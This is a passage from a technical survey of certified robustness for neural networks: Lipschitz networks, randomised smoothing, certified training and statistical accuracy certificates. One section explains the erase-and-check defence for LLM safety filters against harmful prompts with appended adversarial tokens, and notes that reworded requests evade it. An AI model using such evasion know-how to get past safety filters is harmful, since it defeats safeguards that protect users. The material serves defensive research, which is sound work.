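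An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is so small that a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than one storage step. A certificate at this radius gives little protection in the ℓ∞ norm. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a network with 70.6% certified accuracy at this radius, but an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 reduces its accuracy to 21.0%. The corners of that ℓ∞ ball are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the original image, about twelve times the certified radius.

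This method does not work for standard transformers, because their attention has no Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does. Some variants do have a Lipschitz constant, but Delattre and Cao note that the known bounds grow with the length of the text and are too large to be useful at thousands of tokens. Hu and colleagues leave attention out and mix information across the image by shifting some of the features one position sideways, up or down.

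Lipschitz certificates can also be false because of how the software does its arithmetic. The usual way to estimate how far a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and every certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo, a Lipschitz certifier, that found exploitable flaws in its code. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks inside that radius succeeded far too often for this to be true. Certificates can be false even if the certifier uses exact arithmetic, because the network still rounds when it runs. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier. Someone who controls the weights can arrange false certificates for ordinary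 test images at standard radii. To account for rounding, the certifier must bound the rounding error separately and allow for it in the certificate.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify x, g considers copies of x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every input value, and returns the class that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the following. If f answers A on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half, then g answers A everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

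R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.1.

The proof looks for the worst possible f:

1. If an attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The attack can succeed only if A's share of the moved cloud drops to half or less.
2. Suppose we know only that f answers A on a share p of the original cloud. The worst f then puts its A region where it catches as little as possible of the moved cloud.
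3. Those are the places where the moved cloud is thin relative to the original one. For Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side away from the attack.
4. For a share p of the original cloud to lie on A's side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud crosses the boundary, so the attacker has to move x at least that far.

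This worst f is a possible classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone. The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate, because smoothing limits the rate at which Φ⁻¹(p) changes with x to at most 1/σ, whatever f is. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives R.

With σ = 0.5, the example network classifies 88% of the noisy copies of (1, 1) as A, so R is about 0.59. Without added noise, the network's classification first changes at an ℓ2 distance of 0.625 from (1, 1).

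### The ceiling set by the sample count

For a real network, p has to be estimated. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues guesses the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then draws 100,000 new copies and counts how many the network assigns to that class. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound, which exceeds p with probability at most β, and uses the bound in place of p in the formula. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

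Suppose all 100,000 copies agree, with σ = 0.5 and β = 0.001. If the true share is p, the chance of a unanimous result is p^100,000. This equals 0.001 at

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.999931.

If the share were any smaller, the chance of a unanimous result would be below β, so the lower bound is 0.999931. Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is 3.81, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9.

No input can get a larger radius with these settings. Even a classifier that always gives the same answer, and is therefore robust at any radius, gets 1.9. More samples raise the ceiling very slowly:

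| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Doubling σ doubles the ceiling, but the added noise also makes f misclassify more copies. The sample count matters less when the vote is less one-sided. If 90% of the copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.56 with 1,000 copies and 0.63 with 100,000. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for the radius lost by using fewer samples and applies it to models that take both pictures and text.

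### What exactly is certified

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f. At (0.4, 0.4), the example network outputs A with a margin of 0.05. But with σ = 0.5, it outputs B on about 60% of the noisy copies of that point, so g outputs B. A company that certifies g and then deploys f without the noise has no guarantee.

Users also have to estimate g's answer by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies per image, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attack within the certified radius cannot change g's answer, but one near the edge can make the vote so close that the procedure keeps abstaining.

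Hu and colleagues argue that a failure probability of even 0.1% per image rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more samples. But in the unanimous case above, cutting the failure probability β from one in a thousand to one in a million takes no extra samples and only reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.82.

The computing time is harder to avoid. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 images of the validation set at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Most studies therefore certify 1,000 images or fewer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by approximating the network with a linear function near each input and calculating much of the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. It also reports far higher certified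 accuracies than earlier smoothing, such as 76.1% compared with 29.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3 in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to the input). Because these certificates rely on an approximation, the higher figures count as progress in certified accuracy only if there is a proven bound on the approximation error.

### Removing the noise first

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on them. Even then, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

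Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a diffusion model in front of the classifier instead. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step, so they are already trained to remove Gaussian noise. The theorem holds for any f, so it also holds when f is a denoiser followed by a classifier, and neither part needs retraining. Removing all the noise in one step worked better than the usual gradual process, probably because the latter adds fresh noise along the way and loses information about the original image.

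On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from the previous best of 57.0% to 71.1%, and at a radius of 1 from 44.6% to 54.3%. At a radius of 3 it reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Heavy noise destroys so much of the picture that the denoiser fills in details that can belong to the wrong class. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace part of the lost accuracy to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise, which leave the classifier with pictures unlike those it trained on. They search for the noise that causes the most damaging errors and retrain the classifier on the resulting pictures. This improves certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the classifier is no longer off-the-shelf.

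Denoised smoothing certifies 54.3% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for the best Lipschitz network. But Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 runs per image for denoised smoothing, while the Lipschitz network needs one, so only the Lipschitz network is practical for a camera that has to react in real time. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) finds the same trade-off for networks that label every pixel of an image.

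### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ changes

Smoothing's ℓ2 certificates also cover ℓ∞ changes, but only small ones. If each of d input values changes by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R certifies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ceiling of 1.9 gives 8.8/255, just above the usual radius of 8/255. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same ceiling gives only 1.25/255. Certifying 8/255 for the ImageNet picture with 100,000 samples would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

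A different kind of noise would not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across the input values, with variance σ². With p1 and p2 for the vote shares of the top two classes, and p1 at least one half, they proved that the certifiable ℓ∞ radius is at most

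(σ / (2√(2d))) · (1/√(1 − p1) + 1/√p2).

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the input values. As in the earlier example of a weighted sum, changing all d values by ε in the same direction shifts the sum by εd, while independent noise mostly cancels and shifts it by only about σ√d. The attack therefore shifts the sum much more than the noise does once ε is well above σ/√d.

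*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result without assuming independence. If noise guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every possible base classifier, the variance of that noise in at least 99% of the input values must grow in proportion to ε²d. Certifying in ℓ2 and dividing by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do. Both theorems concern guarantees that treat the classifier as a black box, so a method that also uses knowledge of the particular network could do better.

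For ℓ2 changes, the effect of dimension is less clear. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a theorem that limits the ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball holding roughly the top class's share of the noise. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a typical length of σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ in any dimension. Cohen and colleagues say that larger images tolerate a larger σ, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the noise on them averages out.

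### From pixels to words

Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word, so smoothing for text hides, deletes or replaces words at random. The size of a change is then counted in words or tokens.

Take a review of 100 words and a classifier that sees only 10 of them, chosen at random, with the rest masked. If an attacker replaces three words, the chance that the classifier sees at least one of them is

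1 − (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.27.

In all other draws, the masked text is unchanged. A class with 80% of the votes therefore keeps at least 53%, and the answer is certified against any three replacements. With four, the guaranteed share falls to 45% and the certificate fails. The classifier also has to recognise the class from a tenth of the words, which is feasible for the tone of a film review but not for a question whose answer depends on a single "not".

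Random deletion covers an attacker who inserts words and shifts all the later ones, which masking in fixed positions does not. Its certificates use edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate from text to text, because long texts can lose more tokens and still be understood. Lipschitz constants also work here. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method that bounds how much a text classifier's scores can change per edit and certifies a number of edits in a single run.

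Each certificate for a large language model requires running the model many times. *CluCERT* (2025) aims to reduce this computation for attacks that swap words for synonyms, where a single swap can reverse a model's judgement of whether a text is positive. It filters the text, then computes the certified radius on what remains, so the guarantee applies to changes to the filtered text.

The strongest promises concern harmful prompts with extra tokens added to get past a safety filter. Delattre and Cao explain a defence called erase-and-check, which needs no random noise. For attacks that add up to d tokens at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

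1. Run the safety filter on the full prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added d tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt. The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unattacked harmful prompts. A filter that detects 95% of them would still detect 95% after an attacker adds any ending of up to 20 tokens, but each prompt requires 21 filter runs. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that deletion-based certificates can have very large radii against added endings and depend heavily on the filter's accuracy.

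The number of filter runs rises steeply when the attacker can put tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens, checking every way to erase up to three of them takes 166,751 runs. Harmless prompts are also more likely to be flagged, since each version checked is another chance for a false alarm. The certificate covers only added tokens. An attacker who rewords the request creates a new prompt, which the filter may not recognise as harmful even with no tokens added.

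## Training for provability, and the gap between proved and tested accuracy

Lipschitz networks get their certificates from special layers. An ordinary ReLU network can also become easier to certify, but only if it is trained for that purpose, which is called certified training. This raises certified accuracy from almost nothing to useful levels but greatly reduces clean accuracy.

### Why other networks are hard to certify

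A normally trained network usually has no certificates because it isn't robust. Attacks succeed on almost every image, and robustness can't be proved for an image on which an attack succeeds.

Adversarial training (training on attacked images) makes a network much more resistant to attacks, but verifiers can still prove very little about its robustness. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network used in most work on certified training. After training with PGD for a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the network had a clean accuracy of 88.67% and an accuracy under attack of 72.41%. A complete verifier with 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten test images. This is a small sample, and even if 26% of images were certifiable, all ten would fail 5% of the time. De Palma tested 500 images on a similar network,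 with up to 600 seconds each, and certified 1.2%.

Attack training rewards a positive margin at the points the attack finds, but not a margin that is easy to bound. Many neurons stay unstable, which loosens the bounds and leaves too many cases for branch and bound to check. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by sampling 50 points around each image. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, attack training left about three times as many unstable neurons as training on interval bounds did.

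### Training on the bound itself

Attack training minimises the loss at the point an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by replacing the margin in the usual loss with a provable lower bound.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). For the example network at (1, 1) with a radius of 0.5, the lowest margin is 0.25, so a perfect attack gives a loss of 0.58. Interval bounds prove only that the margin is above −0.75, and a margin of −0.75 gives a loss of 1.14. Training that lowers this second loss raises the provable margin, and the point is certified once the provable margin is positive.

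The interval bounds on an untrained network's outputs are so wide that training on them from the start is unstable. Training therefore begins with the ordinary loss and gradually increases the perturbation radius from zero.

Interval training also restricts the network more than robustness requires, an effect known as over-regularisation. Let the weight on the example's second hidden neuron be −v, with v = 1 at the start. The interval bound on the margin is then

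1 − v − 0.75 = 0.25 − v,

so training on the bound pushes v down. At v = 0 the bound reaches 0.25 and the property is proved. But the true lowest margin in the square is 0.25 for every v from 0 to 1, so the network has become easier to certify without becoming any more robust. It has also lost the neuron that made it answer B at (1, 0), where the margin has risen from −0.75 to 0.25. If that point belongs to class B, the network now gets it wrong.

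An attack loss would not have changed v, because the neuron outputs 0 at the worst point, (0.5, 0.5). Interval training is known to switch off neurons in real networks too. It reduces CNN-7's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.27% with normal training to 67.49% at a radius of 2/255.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Newer methods use the interval loss more sparingly. MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average:

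L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bound.

With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 1.14 ≈ 0.63. The push on v is a tenth as strong as before, so a training point at (1, 0) can more easily outweigh it.

SABR, from 2023, computes intervals over a small box around the point an attack finds. In the example, a box of half-width 0.1 in the worst corner of the square is centred at (0.6, 0.6). The interval bound there is 1 − 0.2 − 0.75 = 0.05, which is much closer to the true minimum than −0.75.

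Neither loss is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates still hold, because a sound verifier produces them after training without relying on the training loss.

Mao and colleagues measured all of these methods on CNN-7 and CIFAR-10. EDAC is a refined form of attack training.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Under attack | Certified | Clean, 8/255 | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
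| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images | 78.71% | 35.93% | 0 of 10 images |
| EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | 0 of 10 images | 78.95% | 42.48% | 0 of 10 images |
| Intervals | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on interval training by 11 points in clean accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At 8/255 it gains about 6 points in clean accuracy and almost nothing in certified accuracy.

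That stall does not seem to come from poor tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran an automated search over each method's settings and compared the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, plain interval training, a method from 2018, was still among the best when clean accuracy had priority. One network trained this way reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy. At 2/255, the newer methods were clearly ahead.

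Researchers in this field also commonly tune their settings on the test set. This doesn't invalidate the individual proofs, but it makes the published results overstate performance on new images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. They took those images from the training set, which may have left less data to learn from and caused part of the drop.

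### Why looser bounds train better

In practice, linear bounds are worse for training than intervals, even though they are much tighter. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with different bounds and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3. Intervals gave 86.8%, CROWN 70.2% and a zonotope method 69.8%.

A strictly tighter bound proves everything a looser one does, so the best parameters for the looser bound are at least as good for the tighter one. With a perfect training algorithm, the tighter bound could therefore never do worse. The study compared intervals with one strictly tighter method, and that method still reached only 83.7%. Gradient-based training must be failing to find the good parameters.

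Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons. One is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN's original rule for the lower line under an unstable ReLU sets the slope to 0 if the neuron's input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and to 1 otherwise. For the earlier expression ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5·x1, the range is exactly balanced, so the slope is 0 and the bound is −0.75. Adding a tiny positive bias to the neuron changes the slope to 1, and the bound drops to about −1.25. The gradient doesn't capture this jump, so a training step can leave the loss much higher than expected.

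The other reason is sensitivity to changes in the weights. Zonotope bounds have no such jumps, but the slope of their lines is u/(u − l), where l and u are limits that depend on all the weights in earlier layers. The loss can therefore curve sharply as the weights change, which makes a gradient step less reliable. Interval bounds are continuous and much less sensitive.

These explanations fit the experiments well but have not led to an easy remedy. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the tighter bounds to improve one property, another often got worse. Intervals also have an advantage that does not appear when bounds are compared on a fixed network, because training can change the network to make interval bounds tighter. In the example, the interval bound is off by 1 at v = 1 and exact at v = 0.

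### What the timeouts hide

The 2026 verification competition included six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results below, except for the last column, which gives the range in which the true robust accuracy must lie. The low end counts only the certified images, and the high end also counts the undecided ones.

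| Data set and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
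| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher than the wide one's, but the wide network has more than twice as many undecided images, and the ranges overlap. If the same share of undecided images is truly robust in both networks, the wide network is more robust whenever that share is above 74%. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so none of these comparisons settles which network is more robust. For someone who needs a proof, the certified figures still show which network offers more guarantees today.

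Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using about 35 days of computing time in total. A shorter limit would save most of that time. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found the same best trade-offs with a 100-second limit, which cut the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Where the gap comes from

The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel found on RobustBench, with its 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, is a version of WRN-94-16, a 94-layer network with about 366 million parameters. Its training also used generated images. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy of 35.41% on CNN-7 is 40 points lower. This looks like the price of having a proof, but the figures from Mao and colleagues suggest that most of it has other causes:

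| Step at 8/255 | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader, under attack | 75.28% | |
| CNN-7 with EDAC, under attack | 42.48% | 32.8 points |
| CNN-7 with MTL-IBP, under attack | 36.02% | 6.5 points |
| CNN-7 with MTL-IBP, certified | 35.41% | 0.6 points |

The largest difference is between two attack-trained networks, and it comes from network size, data and training technique. Neither network has a meaningful number of proofs. Provability still matters indirectly, because researchers use small networks like CNN-7 partly so that verifiers can handle them.

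Certified training lowers accuracy under attack by 6.5 points, and loose proofs account for at most the remaining 0.6 points of the gap. Clean accuracy falls much more, by about 25 points. At 2/255, certified training lowers accuracy under attack by 4.7 points, and loose proofs may account for up to 3.3 more.

This breakdown treats the attack results as the true robust accuracy, but they are only upper bounds. The true robust accuracy of the MTL-IBP network lies between 35.41% and 36.02%. For the EDAC network, it could be anywhere between nearly zero and 42.48%. If the attacks missed failures on 7% of the test images, the EDAC network would be the less robust of the two. That many missed failures seems unlikely, because attack training has held up well against years of stronger attacks, but nobody has ruled it out. The verifier's failure to certify these networks is little evidence either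 way, because the verifier only ran out of time.

To separate the causes of the gap, researchers could take the images on which an attack-trained network withstands attack but has no proof of robustness, and give a verifier and a range of new attacks much more time on them. The results would show how many of these images have counterexamples that earlier attacks missed, and how many are robust but went unproved because the verifier's bounds were too loose. Researchers could also attack-train networks small enough for exact verification and measure how far accuracy under attack overstates true robust accuracy. The close agreement between attacks and proofs on certified networks cannot replace these experiments, because those networks have fewer unstable neurons, which makes counterexamples as well as proofs easier to find.

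SortNet, a Lipschitz network designed for the ℓ∞ norm, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Higher certified accuracy is therefore possible on this task than the level of about 35% at which ReLU networks have stalled. At 2/255, though, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%.

Mao and colleagues also checked whether different certified training methods fail on the same images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, six networks all lacked a certificate for the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no such images. Some images are evidently hard for all these methods, perhaps because they lie close to images of another digit. Better tuning of any one method is unlikely to help with them.

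### Learning from attack-trained teachers

Attack-trained networks have much better clean accuracy than certified ones, so two 2026 papers use distillation, training a certified student network to imitate an attack-trained teacher. Both papers use CNN-7 networks for the teacher and the student.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the outputs of the last hidden layer. It adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the student's outputs for altered versions of an image and the teacher's outputs for the original. The rest of the loss is CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP but averages the margins instead of the losses.

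*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which trains a student on attacked images to match the class probabilities that a teacher gives for the originals. This matching loss replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP, and the interval loss stays the same. One possible advantage is that the student has a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the ideal difference between the two scores is ln 8, or about 2.1, whereas the ordinary attack loss always rewards a larger margin.

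| Network | Clean, certified at 2/255 | Clean, certified at 8/255 | Clean, certified on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 79.83%, 63.51% | 54.13%, 34.89% | 41.31%, 26.45% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 43.86%, 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |
| Competition's CNN-7 | 83.54%, 66.04% | 57.19%, 35.49% | 41.21%, 27.81% |

Averaged over six training runs, CC-Dist's gains over CC-IBP are larger than the random variation, except for certified accuracy at 8/255. AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist but lower clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 5.4 points in certified accuracy at 2/255 in the same set-up. But that test used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and the lead over CC-Dist's published results is only about half a point.

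The competition's CNN-7, which Ladner and colleagues describe simply as trained with MTL-IBP, beats both distilled networks at 2/255 on both measures. The verification time limits differed, but that cannot explain the difference in clean accuracy. Better training settings may therefore help at least as much as a teacher, and combining the two could help even more.

At the larger radius, 8/255, the students are still far less accurate than their teachers. AD-CERT's teacher has a clean accuracy of 73.55% and an accuracy under attack of 41.99%, while the student has 53.69% and 36.69%. Imitation itself seems to reduce accuracy very little. When Melis and colleagues removed the interval loss, a student reached 77.08% clean accuracy and 41.64% under attack, close to its teacher's 78.95% and 42.48%. Almost all of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the interval loss, which also makes the student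 certifiable.

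## Certificates of accuracy on new data

Certified accuracy describes a model's performance on a test set, but users care about its performance on new images. An accuracy certificate puts an upper limit on the share of inputs the model gets wrong when they come from a given distribution, the mix of cases that occur in use. This is a guarantee about an average, whereas a robustness certificate covers every input in a set, however unlikely.

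Neither a robustness certificate nor an accuracy certificate implies the other. The example network is not robust over the square of points within 0.63 of (1, 1), but it misclassifies only 0.4% of that square. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, a certificate that the network's error rate is at most 5% would be true.

### A test plus a theorem

To certify an error rate, a developer fixes the model, draws N cases independently from the distribution met in use, and counts the errors. A theorem then limits how far luck can have lowered the measured error. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who need such limits for accuracy floors that hold across updates, use two inequalities. Each holds with probability at least 1 − β:

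- Hoeffding: true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/β) / 2N)
- Chebyshev: true error ≤ measured error + √(σ² / Nβ)

Here σ² is the variance of a single outcome. It is unknown, but it can't exceed 0.25 for an outcome that is either right or wrong.

Suppose the error threshold τ is 5%, β is 1%, and there are 10,000 held-out cases that played no part in training or choosing the model. Hoeffding's margin is √(4.605/20,000), or 1.5 percentage points, so the measured error must be at most 3.5%. Chebyshev's margin is √(0.25/100), or 5 points, so the measured error would have to be zero. With 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin grows to 4.8 points and Chebyshev's to 15.8.

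| Inequality | Errors allowed in 10,000 cases | Errors allowed in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, worst variance | 0 | certificate impossible |
| Hoeffding | 348 | 2 |
| Chernoff | 435 | 30 |

Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance. Hoeffding's also uses the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1, which makes large deviations exponentially unlikely, so a smaller β enlarges the margin very little. The Chernoff bound in the last row also accounts for the error rate, since a model that rarely errs has less random variation. It has no simple formula, but a computer can easily compute it.

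The choice of bound matters most for rare failures. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives the example of showing, with 95% confidence (β = 5%), that a model gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052% of the time. A test based on the Chernoff bound needed fewer than 10,000 samples. Hoeffding's inequality would need more than 5 million, even if none of the answers were ridiculous.

The theorem applies only if the cases are drawn independently from the distribution. Ten frames from one video are not independent, and a sample to which someone has added extra difficult or interesting examples no longer represents the distribution.

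### From robust test images to robust accuracy in the population

The same inequalities bound certified accuracy on new data. They apply when the test images are drawn independently, because each image either counts towards certified accuracy or does not. The verification competition's CNN-7 had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Subtracting 1.5 points gives 64.5%, which is a lower bound, with 99% confidence, on the network's robust accuracy over all images from the same source.

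Randomised smoothing adds a second source of error, because some of the certificates may be false. Cohen and colleagues show how to correct for this. With 1,000 images and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each, the chance of more than four false certificates is below 1%, so the correction subtracts 0.4 points. Extending the result from these images to the population subtracts another 4.8 points, by Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that either correction is too small is at most 2%.

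The population must also consist of meaningful inputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it with a probabilistic program that generates such inputs. They then estimate how robustness varies over that population, using a sampling method that concentrates on rare failures. The resulting statistical guarantee covers the inputs the program generates, so it applies to real inputs only as far as the program imitates them.

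### When the sample helped to choose the model

All these margins assume that the model was fixed before anyone looked at the sample. Suppose a developer tests 100 models on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best. If every model has a true error of 5% and their mistakes are independent, the chosen model's measured error will typically be about 3.3%. The difference is due to luck, and the plain margin doesn't account for choosing the best of 100. The habit of tuning certified training on the test set causes the same problem, so the 64.5% above is reliable only if nobody used those images to choose the network or its settings.

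One remedy is to make the bound hold for all K candidate models at once, by allowing each model's bound a failure probability of β/K. This changes ln(1/β) to ln(K/β) in Hoeffding's formula. With 10,000 cases and β = 1%, the margin grows from 1.5 points for one model to 2.1 for 100 models and 3.0 for a million.

But training selects from far more than a million models. The small MNIST network has 478,000 parameters stored at 32 bits each, so it has 2^15,296,000 possible settings, and the margin for all of them is about 2,300 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

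PAC-Bayes bounds divide the failure probability unequally. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developer gives every possible model a weight, called the prior, and simple models get more of it. In general these bounds cover a random choice among models, but for a single model that takes b bits to describe, a simple version is

true error ≤ measured error + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

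The measured error can now come from the training data. If a large pretrained model was fixed beforehand, it adds nothing to b, so only the fine-tuning update has to be short.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to guardrail models, which decide whether another model's answers are safe. It compresses the fine-tuning update of an 8-billion-parameter model to as little as 80 bits. With 300,000 training cases and β = 5%, the simple formula adds 1 percentage point for an 80-bit update. An ordinary fine-tuning update takes at least 800,000 bits, which would add at least 96 points.

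On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, the certified error rates for five guardrail models range from 16.9% to 22.6%. These bounds are tight, since the measured test errors range from 16.2% to 21.3%. On a different benchmark, with only 792 training cases, the certified rates are higher, between 36% and 40%.

A held-out test often gives bounds as tight as PAC-Bayes or tighter. On the two smallest of the four benchmarks, Lamb and colleagues found that holding out about 10% of the training data gave tighter bounds than PAC-Bayes. The extreme compression also increases the error rate. Ordinary fine-tuning has an error rate of about 14% on BeaverTails, and testing it on 30,000 held-out cases would certify an error rate of at most about 15%, below the best PAC-Bayes figure. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when labelled data are too scarce to set aside.

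Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend the approach to models trained by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The bound depends only on the student model's description, so they train a large teacher model freely, then transfer its skill to a student whose update is tiny. Their lower bounds on accuracy come within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

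### Proofs from understanding how a network works

An accuracy certificate doesn't require sampling if there are few enough inputs to test them all, or if someone understands the network well enough to check many inputs at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, all equally likely. The transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number that gets the most attention.

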